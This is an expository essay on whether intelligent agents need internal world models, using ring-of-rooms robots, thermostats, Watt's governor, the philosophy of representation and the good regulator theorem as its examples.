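# Does intelligent behaviour require an internal model of the world?

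## Policies, feedback and models

An internal model of the world is a part of an agent that the agent can use to work out what would happen if it took a given action. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a program that plays a game. Psychologists, control engineers and artificial intelligence researchers have long disputed whether an agent needs such a model to act well. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms survive by carrying "working models" of the physical world in their minds. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later argued that the world is its own best model.

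Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) point out in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that an agent with a perfect model and unlimited time to compute can always act as well as possible, because it can work out the outcome of every action and take the best. The dispute is about the converse, whether an agent that acts well must have a model.

### A table of moves

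A simple example is a robot in a building with four rooms, A, B, C and D, joined in a ring. The robot can move one room clockwise (A to B, B to C, C to D or D to A) or one room anticlockwise. Its current room is the *state* and the move it makes is the *action*. For now, its job is to reach D and stop there.

The simplest robot for this job carries a table: in A go anticlockwise, in B clockwise, in C clockwise, in D stop. (Both ways take two moves from B, so the choice of clockwise there is arbitrary.) A rule that gives an action for each input is a *policy*. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the general form as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a, given the history h of everything the agent has observed and done, and the goal g. The table is a special case. It uses only the present room from the history, its goal is fixed, and it always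 gives the same action in the same room. It is also a *reflexive policy*, because it goes from input to action without predicting the action's result.

A robot using the table can still recover from accidents. Suppose its wheels slip, so that one move in ten leaves it where it was. A robot that starts in B and follows a fixed list of two clockwise moves fails to reach D 19 times in 100. The robot with the table checks which room it is in after every move and continues from there. This is *feedback*, in which the result of each action becomes input to the next. Engineers use *feedback control* more narrowly to mean acting on the measured difference between a quantity and its target, as a thermostat does with temperature.

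A policy may also use *stored state*, a record that the robot carries from one moment to the next. If the lights are off, the camera cannot tell the rooms apart. But if the robot starts in a known room and its wheels don't slip, it can keep a note of which room it is in, called a *state representation*. It changes the note from A to B after a clockwise move, and so on, and looks up the noted room in its table.

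If the robot's wheels slip and its camera is dim, the note has to become a set of probabilities, which Zhu calls a belief state. Suppose the robot starts in A and moves clockwise, so that it is now in B with probability 0.9 and still in A with probability 0.1. The camera reports B 80 per cent of the time when the robot is in B and 20 per cent of the time when it is in A. If the camera now reports B, the probability that the robot is in B rises to 0.72/0.74, or about 97 per cent. This update involves prediction, because its first step depends on where moves lead. But the robot predicts only the result of the move it has just made, to estimate where it is, and it still looks up its next move in the table.

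### A map and a search

A different robot carries no list of moves to make, only a map of where each move leads:

| From | Clockwise leads to | Anticlockwise leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | D |
| B | C | A |
| C | D | B |
| D | A | C |

These eight entries are a *transition function*, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. Here every probability is 0 or 1. *Prediction* means reading off an entry, or chaining several. *Planning* means choosing an action by comparing the predicted results of the alternatives. If the robot is in B and the goal is D, a search first tries single moves, which lead to C and A, and then pairs of moves. Two clockwise moves lead to D, so the robot makes the first, checks where it is and searches again. Control engineers use the term model predictive control for planning several steps, taking one and then planning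 again. This method uses both feedback and prediction.

If the goal changes to A, the old table still sends the robot to D, even if it starts in A, so somebody has to write a new table. The map robot needs only a new letter in its search. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) describes this as one of the main attractions of learning how the world works separately from learning what to do in it. A model of the dynamics remains usable when the goal changes, whereas an agent that has learned only a policy for one task must start again.

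In the next case, the door between D and A is locked, the robot is in D, and the goal is still A. A robot with a fresh table for A, which has "clockwise" in the line for D, pushes against the door for ever. The map robot does the same until something corrects its map, because the map still has clockwise from D leading to A and every new search returns the same answer. With a rule that overwrites an entry whenever the result of a move differs from it, one failed push is enough to correct the map. The map then has clockwise from D leading to D, and the search finds the long way round through C and B. The correction also changes the robot's route from C. The two routes from C to A used to tie, and the robot would have gone clockwise through D. It now goes anticlockwise, although it has never met the locked door on a trip from C.

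A robot can get from any room to any other in a ring with one locked door without a map or any predictions. It needs to store only one bit, its current direction. It keeps going in that direction, turns round if a door does not open, and stops at the goal. However, it may travel further than necessary. If it starts in C, heading clockwise, and its goal is the adjacent room B, it moves to D, finds the next door locked, and goes back through C to B. This takes three moves and a failed push on the locked door, when one move would have been enough. Whether a task needs a model therefore depends partly on how well the agent has to perform it.

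### One table for every goal

The author of the tables has a better reply to the change of goal, which is to write a row for each:

| Goal | In A | In B | In C | In D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stop | anticlockwise | clockwise | clockwise |
| B | clockwise | stop | anticlockwise | clockwise |
| C | clockwise | clockwise | stop | anticlockwise |
| D | anticlockwise | clockwise | clockwise | stop |

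This is a *goal-conditioned policy*, one that takes the goal as an input. If the map robot's search also picks the clockwise route when two routes tie, the two robots do the same thing in all sixteen combinations of room and goal, so nobody can tell them apart by watching.

The two robots behave differently when the door locks, because the table has no row for a locked door. The author can add rows for this. If a lamp over each of the four doors shows whether it is locked, the table needs a row for every combination of goal, lamp pattern and room. That makes 4 × 16 × 4, or 256 entries, and the table robot again matches a map robot that reads the same lamps. A ring of ten rooms would need 102,400 entries in the table, against twenty in the map. However large the table is, some possible change will be missing from it. If someone swaps the motor wires, so that the command "clockwise" moves the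 robot anticlockwise, the table robot fails. A map robot eventually reaches the goal if it corrects its entries and tries untested moves when its search finds no route. Maps have limits too. A door that opens on every third push would defeat this map robot, because its entries have no place for a count.

### Three claims to keep apart

Someone who says that an agent "has a model" may be making any of three claims.

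The weakest is that the agent carries *encoded information*, meaning that a person who examines it can infer facts about its world. Even the four-line table for D meets this condition. A reader who knows that it lists the quickest moves can tell from the line for A that going anticlockwise reaches D at least as fast as going clockwise. Harwood and colleagues calculated how much such a reader learns. Their reader knows that there are n states and m actions but not where the actions lead, and treats every possible transition function as equally likely. A policy assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. If one policy is best in some world, then swapping the effects of the two actions wherever a second policy chooses differently produces a world in which the second policy is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible worlds. Learning which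 one is best narrows the possible worlds to a fraction 1/mⁿ of them, which gives n log₂ m bits of information. This is the *mutual information* between policy and world, the average number of bits that knowing one gives about the other.

Four rooms with two possible moves in each make 4 bits. All four rooms need a move because the agents in the proof never halt. The proof also excludes worlds where two policies tie. These have probability zero under the reader's assumptions, although the perfectly regular ring is one of them. The result holds for any reward that differs between at least two states. It is exact but modest, since a full transition function for four states and two actions takes 24 independent probabilities. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form the information takes inside the agent, and a table with four entries can hold it.

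A stronger claim is that the agent contains a *predictive model*, something that shows what would follow from an action nobody has taken. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), defines a model as "reversible access" to the dynamics, meaning that the agent can query any action in any state, in any order, including several actions from the same state. A robot does not have this access to the building itself, because to find out what clockwise does in C it must first get to C, and trying the action then takes it away from C. The map does provide this access, but the all-goals table does not, because it lists what to do in C but not where that leads. A clever reader might deduce the answer from the rest of the table, but the prediction would then be the reader's and not part of the table.

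The strongest claim is that the agent *uses* its predictive model to choose its actions. Suppose an engineer installs the map in the table robot only to draw the building on a screen. The robot now contains a predictive model that plays no part in its moves. An *intervention* on the map can reveal this, but watching the robot cannot. Suppose all the doors are open, each robot is in D with A as its goal, and each robot's map is altered to show no way clockwise from D. The map robot sets off the long way round, while the table robot still goes clockwise through the open door.

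### Training with a model and running without one

In the examples so far, people have written the tables and the map by hand. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn to act from rewards, a *model-based* learner uses a transition function that it has learned or been given. The simplest way to learn one is to count. Moerland and colleagues give the estimate as n(s, a, s′) / Σ n(s, a, s′), which is the number of times action a in state s led to s′, divided by the number of times the agent tried a in s. If nine of ten clockwise moves from D ended in A and one ended in D, the entries are 0.9 and 0.1.

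A *model-free* learner does not use the transition function. It may adjust its policy directly, or it may learn a value for each action in each state, which is the total reward it can expect from there. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching D, discounted by a tenth for each extra move. From A, the correct values are then 1 for anticlockwise and 0.81 for clockwise. After every move, the robot adjusts the value of that move slightly towards the reward it received plus the discounted best value in the room it has reached. These values are forecasts in a sense, but only of reward for one goal, and they do not identify the next room. If the goal moves to A, they are no longer correct. The distinction between the two kinds of learner is not sharp. Many model-free programs keep a log of past moves and continue to learn from it, and Moerland and colleagues note that such a log can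 itself be regarded as a table of transitions.

How an agent learned is separate from how it runs. An engineer could produce the all-goals table by running the map robot's search for all sixteen cases, writing down the answers and deleting the map. The finished robot would not plan, even though planning supplied every entry in its table. Control engineers have long worked this way. In the *linear quadratic regulator*, which Zhu describes, the designer writes down how a deviation s from the target develops under a control action a, say as s(t+1) = F s(t) + G a(t) + noise, and decides how heavily to penalise deviations and effort. The designer then computes a gain K from F, G and the penalties. The running controller only measures s and applies a = −K s, so it does not need F or G.

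A learned model can take the designer's place. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, built Dreamer, a program that handled over 150 tasks with a single configuration and learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. One of its networks predicts the outcomes of actions. Another, the actor, learns what to do only from predicted sequences that extend 16 steps ahead. In the real game, the actor picks each action "without lookahead planning". It still depends on the predicting network, however, because its input is an internal state that this network updates from past actions and new observations. Part of the model therefore stays in use as a record of the current situation, much like the robot's note in the dark. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained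 a successor, Dreamer 4, using only recordings of play. They improved its policy entirely inside the learned model, and it still obtained diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

The simulator need not be a learned one that shares parts with the policy. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) reports a policy trained entirely in simulation and then moved to real Franka Panda robot arms. It succeeded in 21 of 24 trials, and each control step took 9 of the available 50 milliseconds on a laptop processor. In two of the successes, the arm missed its first grasp, recovered and finished the task. With only 24 trials, this is a feasibility study, as stated in the paper, but it shows that a policy that learned its skill in a simulator can work on a real robot. Training with a model is therefore poor evidence that an agent runs one when it acts. Training without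 an explicit model is no better evidence that an agent lacks one, since the network might still form an internal predictor during training.

### The two questions at issue

Researchers use the term "world model" in different ways. Zhu uses it broadly, for anything learned that represents how an environment is arranged, what condition it is in or how it changes, and that helps an agent to understand, predict or decide. The all-goals table would arguably meet that definition if a robot had learned it, but it would not meet Moerland and colleagues' definition. Oh separates explicit world models, which an agent can run forward, from implicit ones, which contain predictive regularities but have no separate function to run. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* reports that some researchers use the term for whatever makes sense of the present situation and others for whatever predicts the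 future, and it gives priority to understanding. One practical reason to reserve the term for a predictive model of the environment is that "encoded information" can then name what every successful policy in the ring has.

Agreeing on terms does not settle which behaviours need a predictive model. A robot that follows a lookup table and uses feedback reaches its goal even when its wheels slip, and one extra bit of memory gets a robot past a locked door. An argument that prediction is necessary therefore has to rest on a harder task than either of these.

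## What counts as a model

Much of the debate over the word "model" has been about devices simpler than a robot that moves by a lookup table, such as the room thermostat and the speed governor of a steam engine. These are good test cases because nobody disagrees about how they work. If two people agree about every part of a thermostat and still disagree about whether it contains a model of the room, at least some of their disagreement must be about what the word means.

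### The thermostat

A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends and opens or closes a switch. With the dial at 20 degrees, the heater comes on when the strip cools below 20 degrees and goes off when the strip warms above 21. The thermostat keeps no record of earlier temperatures, has no sensor for sunshine or open windows, and has no part that corresponds to the heater or the walls.

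Control engineers use the word "model" fairly precisely, for an identifiable part of a controller that imitates the *plant*, which is whatever the controller acts on. Signals in the model relate to one another as the corresponding quantities in the plant do, so an engineer who feeds in a control action gets out roughly what the plant would do. The Smith predictor, a controller for processes with long delays, runs a simulation alongside the real process and reacts to the simulated result without waiting for the real one. When the real result arrives, the controller corrects for any difference. A thermostat has no part that simulates the plant, so it has no model in this sense.

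Under a looser definition from information theory, a controller has a model of its environment whenever the two share mutual information. Suppose the room is equally likely to be at any of sixteen whole-degree temperatures, from 10 to 25. Specifying the temperature then takes log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Someone can work out the temperature from the bend of the strip, so the strip carries all 4 bits. Even the switch carries some information, because a heater that is on rules out temperatures above 21.

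This definition is precise, but many things satisfy it. A stone on the windowsill is warm when the room is warm, so it also shares information with the room.

A more sweeping objection is that a stone could model anything under a suitable interpretation. Somebody could pair each successive state of the stone with a successive position of the planets and claim that the stone models the solar system. But they would already have to know where the planets are, so the information about the planets would come from the pairing and not from the stone. A fairer test is to fix the interpretation first and then try it on a new case. The stone fails this test as a model of the planets, although it passes as a model of the windowsill's temperature. The objection therefore doesn't make the word "model" useless, but a definition must limit how the interpreter may proceed.

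Someone who prefers the engineers' definition can concede that the strip's curvature may count as a model of the temperature, though a trivial one, with a single variable and no internal structure. But a dial thermometer can contain exactly the same strip, and it regulates nothing. The thermostat regulates because it follows the rule "on below 20, off above 21". That rule describes what the device does, and nothing in the room has the same form.

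This seems right about what is in the device, but the rule could still carry information. Someone who learns the rule, and also that the device keeps rooms comfortable, can infer that the switch controls something that heats. But that person, not the device, makes the inference, and they couldn't make it from the rule alone.

### What the designer knew

Another argument is that the thermostat may use a model indirectly, through its designer. It works only because an engineer knew that the heater would warm the room and chose one that was powerful enough, so the rule is a stored result of the engineer's reasoning. Similarly, a person who repeats yesterday's sensible decision without thinking it through again is still acting sensibly.

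The reply is that the thermostat runs without the engineer's reasoning, just as the table robot still ran after the map that supplied its entries was deleted. The switching depends on the strip and the contacts, not on what the engineer knows. If someone who knew nothing about heating happened to wire up an identical device, it would keep the room just as warm. If someone replaced the heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat would still close its switch in a cold room and make the room colder, a mistake the engineer would spot at once. Natural selection is also a difficulty for the argument, because it produced animals that regulate their body temperature, and no designer held the model.

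The two sides are partly answering different questions. The designer's knowledge helps explain why a working thermostat exists, but not how it keeps the room warm.

Still, a controller's settings do reflect the system for which someone chose them. A cruise control shows how far an observer can get by working backwards. Suppose it opens the throttle in proportion to the error in speed, by the rule o = c(r − p), where r is the target speed, p is the measured speed and c is a fixed gain. The car responds according to dp/dt = k·o + d, where k is the strength of the engine's response and d is the effect of hills and wind. Substituting the rule into this equation gives

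dp/dt = kc(r − p) + d.

An error therefore decays exponentially at the rate kc, and under a steady disturbance the speed settles at r + d/(kc). If kc is 0.5 per second and a hill alone would slow the car by 1 km/h every second, a car with a target of 100 km/h settles at 98 km/h. The controller gets the car most of the way to its target without measuring the hill or having a term for it.

An observer can read into this rule an assumption that the road is flat, because the rule removes the error completely only if there is no lasting disturbance. The observer can also try to infer the car's engine response, k, from the gain, c. If the designer wanted kc to be 0.5 and chose c = 5, then k must be 0.1. But the same gain suits a car with twice the engine response if its designer wanted errors to die away twice as fast, so observers can infer k only if they already know what the designer wanted.

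Some people call this an implicit model. The phrase is useful to a mechanic trying to understand why a controller from one car behaves badly in another, but it is misleading if it suggests that the controller could predict what would happen on a steeper hill. The good regulator theorem is the best-known formal result about models that an observer attributes to a controller.

### Watt's governor

The steam governor raises a similar problem in a more complex device. A steam engine slows down when a factory connects another loom to it and speeds up when the load drops. James Watt's governor counteracts both changes. Two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends hang from a vertical spindle, which turns with the engine's flywheel. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms fall and the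 valve opens.

Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, gives the equation for the angle θ between the arms and the vertical:

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′.

Here ω is the engine's speed, n is a constant relating it to the spindle's speed, g is gravity, l is the length of an arm and r is the resistance to the arm's movement. Once the arms settle at a steady angle, θ″ and θ′ are both zero and cos θ = g/(l n²ω²), so each steady speed has its own angle. If the arms are 40 centimetres long and the spindle turns as fast as the engine, they settle at about 27 degrees at 50 turns a minute and about 52 degrees at 60.

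In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the angle of the arms on Watt's governor does not represent the engine's speed, though it may seem to, and that the governor is a better guide to how minds work than a computer is. He compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one, which would measure the speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure needed, calculate the valve adjustment that would produce this change, and adjust the valve. It would need symbols for speed and pressure. The real governor controls the speed without these measurements or calculations.

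One of van Gelder's arguments is that standard explanations of Watt's governor never mention representations. Bechtel (1998) replies in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that these explanations still rely on one thing standing in for another, whether or not they use the word. The speed of the flywheel cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added arms that turn speed into an angle a linkage can use.

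Van Gelder also points out that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make one represent the other. Bechtel agrees, and adds that a representation must have a *user*, a further process that acts on the information the representation carries about something. In the governor, the user is the valve mechanism. The same requirement helps to explain why researchers described certain cells in the frog's retina as bug detectors. The cells respond to any small blob that moves across their field of view, but the frog responds to their signals in a way appropriate for catching bugs.

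Van Gelder's more interesting argument is that the angle of the arms lags behind the speed whenever the speed is changing, because the arms take time to rise. The valve meanwhile responds to the out-of-date angle. He concludes that talk of a correlation is "grossly inadequate". Bechtel replies that a representation can be late or wrong and still be a representation, and borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. In it, an instrument for detecting radiation leaks has only ever given false alarms, because there has never been a leak. Its alarms still represent leaks, because detecting leaks is what the instrument is for.

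Van Gelder considers his deepest argument to be that the angle of the governor's arms and the speed of the engine determine each other all the time, a relationship too subtle for the ordinary idea of representation. Bechtel's reply seems strongest here, because a thing can stand in for something that it also helps to change. A shopkeeper's stock list represents the stock even though the shopkeeper uses it to decide what to order.

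Weinberger's analysis raises a further difficulty about what the angle of the arms would represent. The governor keeps the engine's speed only approximately constant, although textbooks usually describe it as constant. The speed changes according to Iω′ = P₁ − P, where I is the rotational inertia, P₁ is the torque from the steam and P is the opposing torque from the load. At a steady speed, P₁ must equal P. A heavier load therefore needs a wider valve opening, which requires lower arms and so a slightly lower speed. If the speed were constant, the arms would never move and the valve could not adjust.

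An observer who knows the engine could therefore infer its load from the arm angle of a steadily running governor just as well as they could infer its speed. Mutual information gives no reason to prefer either as what the angle represents. Bechtel can answer that Watt put the arms there to register speed. But Weinberger argues that the governor is better understood as a device that matches the supply of steam to varying demand, and on that description the load is also a good candidate.

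There is also a general objection to Bechtel. The equations predict what the governor will do whether or not anyone calls the angle a representation, so it is unclear what the label adds. One answer is that it helps an engineer redesign the machine. Someone who wants to replace the arms with an electrical sensor needs to know that the arms' job is to pass on the speed, and the equations do not single out that job.

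If Bechtel is right, the angle of the arms records the present speed, or the speed a moment ago, so it is a state representation. It still cannot show what the speed would be if the valve were wider open. The lecture slides *Representation II* class Watt's governor as closed-loop (feedback) control and contrast this with an *emulator*. An emulator stands in for the controlled system, and a controller can run it off-line to plan and consider alternatives. Bechtel's argument does not make the arms an emulator, and Bechtel describes the governor's representations as "very low-level".

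### Running ahead of events

An emulator is close to the working models that Craik thought organisms carry in their minds. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) breaks prediction into three steps. A person translates an external process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and translates the result back into something external. An engineer who calculates the strength of a bridge gets roughly the same result as a full-scale trial would give, without the risk of driving a train over a bridge that might fail.

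Craik points out that machines can also do this. Kelvin's tide predictor is a set of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea, but it adds oscillations of different frequencies, and their sum closely follows the height of the tide at a given place. Craik calls this similarity of working "relation-structure", and defines a model as a physical or chemical system whose relation-structure is similar to that of the process it imitates. The model only has to work like the process in the respects that matter at the time, and it is bound to fail somewhere because it is a different thing.

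The float of a tide gauge is probably a better guide to the present height of the water than any tide predictor built from pulleys, because wind and air pressure affect the float too. If mutual information with the present made something a good model, the gauge would be the better model. But an operator can run the predictor forward to find the height of next Tuesday's tide, which nobody can do with the float. This seems a good reason to have a separate word for the predictor.

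The tide predictor is not enough for choosing actions, because it forecasts what the sea will do but has no setting for what a harbour master might do in response. In Craik's proposal, an organism would carry a "small-scale model" of external reality "and of its own possible actions", so that it could try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arose. This combines a predictive model with planning.

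Craik offers this as a hypothesis and calls the evidence from anatomy and electrophysiology scanty. He also describes the model as an advantage, saying that an organism with one would respond to emergencies in a "fuller, safer, and more competent manner". Organisms without one might still manage well enough, and his claim does not show which tasks they would fail.

### Doing the work of a representation

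A system can also contain a model that plays no role in what the system does. In 2007, the philosopher William Ramsey turned this concern into a test called the *job description challenge*. Ward (2026) explains in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* that Ramsey separates what a representation is about from what makes something function as a representation at all. Anyone who claims that a system contains representations has to show how the content of those representations matters to the way the system uses them.

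Ramsey thinks that many supposed representations don't qualify as representations. One example is the *receptor*, a part that reliably becomes active when some condition holds. The immune system reacts reliably to infections, yet few people would say that its job is to represent them. Ramsey regards receptors as "relay switches", links in a causal chain. If they counted as representations, the theory that thinking involves representations would amount to the trivial claim that some internal states have regular causes. The bent strip in a thermostat seems clearly to be a relay switch, and the governor's arms may well be one too.

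Models that a system uses for simulation count as representations, according to a review of Ramsey's book *Representation Reconsidered* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, because treating the internal states as standing for things in the world explains how the system solves its problem. For example, the map robot in the ring searches through the entry for clockwise from C because that entry stands for a move in the building, and a false entry leads to a bad route.

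Not everyone accepts Ramsey's test. Ward lists several philosophers who think receptors were dismissed too quickly. Facchin (2021), in *Structural Representations do not meet the job description challenge*, instead argues that structural representations, which many philosophers expected to pass the test, also fail it. Facchin's reason is that at least some receptors satisfy even the most demanding account of what structural representations do.

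Similarity of structure may be too weak a condition for counting as a model. The depth of each notch in a door key matches the length of a pin in the lock, and the key works because of this match. A locksmith can also use the key to work out the pin lengths. The key therefore meets the structural condition, but it contains nothing that anyone could run to find out what a different key would do. Structural similarity matters for prediction only when some process can use it to get an answer about a new case.

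Ward's own subject is states that direct behaviour. Among these, the counterpart of a receptor is a *trigger*, which reliably causes one specific behaviour, as when a nerve cell in the spine fires and makes a muscle contract. For Ward, a directive state is a representation only if it helps to bring about an outcome without being tied to one behaviour. The entry "clockwise" in a lookup table looks like a trigger. The letter D in the map robot's search is a better candidate for a representation, because it leads to different moves from different rooms and to a new route when a door locks. The setting on a thermostat's dial might also qualify, since it contributes to heating in a cold room and to no heating in a warm one. If so, a device can represent the outcome it is meant to bring about without having a model of how the world will respond.

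### Four devices

The table below applies the different senses of "model" to four cases. The lookup table is the one that covers every goal in the four-room building. The unread map is the list of eight transitions that an engineer installed in the table robot only to draw the building on a screen, which is off for this comparison.

| Device | Encoded information | Stand-in with a user | Structural model | Predictive model | Prediction used to choose |
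|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, about temperature | Yes, for the switch | Only trivially | No | No |
| Lookup table | Yes, about the layout | Only its input, the present room | Doubtful | No | No |
| Unread map | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flight simulator | Yes | Yes, for the crew | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a crew rehearses on it |

All four carry information, so that sense does not separate any of them. The thermostat passes Bechtel's test because its strip has a user, but it fails the test of prediction because the strip predicts nothing. The unread map gets the opposite results, since it could be used to answer questions about any move but nobody uses it. Following Millikan, one could say that the map still has the function of representing the building, because somebody made it for that purpose. Both fail Ramsey's challenge, which is the strictest here. The thermostat has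 nothing more than a receptor, and the map's content makes no difference to the robot.

The flight simulator also shows that predicting and keeping track are separate abilities. It can predict what an aircraft would do if the pilot cut an engine, but it doesn't track where any real aircraft is. The thermostat has a current reading but makes no predictions. The simulator helps to select actions only when a crew tries a manoeuvre on it and then decides whether to attempt it in a real aircraft.

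### "World model" in 2026

Artificial intelligence researchers have not settled on one of these senses either. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, published in July 2026, acknowledges that there is no consensus and proposes its own definition, "a compression modeling of the state transition processes of the physical world", built with finite computing resources. This definition is close to the predictive sense, because it requires state transitions, which the map of the ring contains and the lookup table leaves out.

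The same paper describes a broader classification by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who divides world models into renderers, which generate images, simulators, which predict changes of state, and planners, which propose actions. A program that only proposes actions could then qualify, even if it doesn't predict their results. The Shanghai team objects that this classification sorts systems by their outputs and leaves open what is inside them. The team also warns that a program can generate realistic video and still be unreliable for control if it gets hidden states or the effects of actions wrong. Poor images, on the other hand, don't rule out a program that keeps track of everything a decision depends on.

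Zhu, writing in October 2026, finds the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and remarks that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. Zhu also gives a mathematical description that helps to keep the two apart. A policy and a predictive model are different parts of a single joint distribution over actions and later observations. For an action a, a next observation o′ and a history h, the rule for joint probabilities gives

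p(a, o′ | h) = p(a | h) × p(o′ | h, a).

The first factor on the right is the policy, and the second is the prediction of what the agent would observe after each action. The formula doesn't link the two, so someone could know exactly how often a robot turns clockwise in room C and have no idea what it will see next. To infer the prediction from the policy, an observer needs a further assumption, such as that the robot chooses well. Harwood, Faustino and Altair made such an assumption when they calculated how much a best policy reveals about its world.

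### Which part is about words

Whether the bend of a thermostat's metal strip counts as a model of the temperature is a verbal question. Suppose a lamp keeps the thermostat 5 degrees warmer than the room. The thermostat will still keep its strip between 20 and 21 degrees, so the room will cool to between 15 and 16. People who say the strip models the temperature and people who deny it will both predict this, because they agree about how the parts work.

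Whether a device contains something that can predict is a factual question, and the answer affects how we should expect the device to behave. A controller that simulated the room could detect that the strip was too warm for the little heat the heater had supplied, if it were built to make that comparison. An ordinary thermostat cannot do this, however we describe it. Van Gelder and Bechtel's dispute over Watt's governor is mostly verbal, since neither expects it to behave differently. But van Gelder's proposal that minds work the same way raises a factual question, because brains might contain parts that predict events, and the governor has none.

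Opening a thermostat is enough to find out whether it contains a model, but a brain or a trained network has no labelled part to look for. If a probe can read the current room from a network's activity, that shows only that the network encodes this information. To show that there is a predictive model, an investigator needs evidence of an internal process that predicts different results for different actions. To show that the agent uses the model, the investigator has to intervene, as was done by altering the robots' maps in the ring.

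## Theorems about regulators

A *regulator* is anything that keeps some quantity steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat or a steam governor does. Since 1970, several researchers have tried to prove that a good regulator must have, or be, a model of the thing it regulates. Such a proof would apply to every regulator that met its assumptions, so nobody would need to inspect the regulator's internal workings. However, the theorems use different mathematical definitions of "model", and most of these definitions require less than a predictive model.

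The best-known result is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They wrote that their theorem changed the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory", and concluded that the brain must model its environment. Researchers still cite the theorem for this conclusion, and Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* lists examples from psychology, neuroscience and robotics. In one, from 2013, psychologists and philosophers used the theorem to argue for internal models that people could use to simulate possible futures.

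### What Conant and Ashby proved

In the theorem, S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which depends only on S and R. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. S is the movement of the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is where the shot goes.

In the proof, a regulator is good if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), measures in bits how widely the outcomes are spread. It is zero when one outcome is certain, whichever outcome that is. A thermostat that almost always brings a room to 350°F (177°C) would therefore be a very good regulator by this measure, an example Harwood (2024) borrows in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

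A small example can illustrate the proof's two steps. Suppose the weather outside a building is cold, mild or hot, each a third of the time, and the regulator can heat, cool or do nothing. The building is comfortable if the regulator heats on cold days, does nothing on mild days and cools on hot days, but chilly if it does nothing on a cold day. Now suppose the regulator responds correctly on mild and hot days, but on cold days it either heats or does nothing, at random with equal probability. The building is then comfortable with probability 5/6 and chilly with probability 1/6, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits.

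If the regulator always heats on cold days instead, probability moves from the less likely outcome to the more likely one. This kind of shift always lowers entropy, here to zero. The same argument applies to any regulator that sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another from the same state of the system. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall, or either one if they are equally common. A regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy must therefore produce a single outcome for each state of the system.

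An optimal regulator might still choose at random between two responses that lead to the same outcome. If the building has two identical heaters, for example, the regulator could pick one at random each cold day. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator has exactly one response to each state. The whole theorem is that the response of the simplest optimal regulator is some function h of the system's state, R = h(S).

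Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, so their theorem does not cover "every good regulator". They say that these exceptions are all needlessly complex. Thobani questions that description, because a device whose responses contain no randomness may be harder to build than a slightly noisy one.

### An identity function and a golf putt

The larger difficulty is that h can be any function. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says that the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper he has seen. He points out that the regulator could be an identity function, which just outputs its input S, and would still count as a model of the system, however complicated the system was.

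The function can also be constant. Thobani imagines a golfer on a green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that any putter angle between 60 and 120 degrees sinks the putt. The simplest optimal regulator uses the same angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. An observer can't learn anything about the hole's location from an angle that never changes, so the angle doesn't even carry encoded information about S. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a model of the system's state, even in the weakest sense distinguished earlier.

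In the building, by contrast, each kind of weather has its own response. Someone who hears the heater can infer that it is cold outside, so the response encodes the weather. But it does so in the same way that the bend of a thermostat's metal strip encodes the temperature, and nobody could use the heater to predict what would happen if the heater were off.

Conant and Ashby considered several mathematical definitions of "similar structure" and remarked that one could make almost any assertion true by adjusting them. They still thought the case they chose was worth stating. Their theorem is a correct result about entropy, but it doesn't support what they went on to say about the brain.

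### Regulators that act on the error

The proof also assumes that the regulator's response can depend directly on the state of the system, which isn't true of many regulators. A room thermostat, for example, senses the temperature of the room, which is the outcome Z, but not the weather.

Conant and Ashby illustrate this difference with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. They call this *error-controlled* regulation. Nerves in the cow's skin also detect cold air, so it can start producing heat before its blood cools, and its blood temperature may even rise. This is *cause-controlled* regulation. Conant and Ashby call error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because it can never reduce the variation in the outcome to zero. They set it aside for most of the paper, but say after the proof that the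 theorem applies to it equally well.

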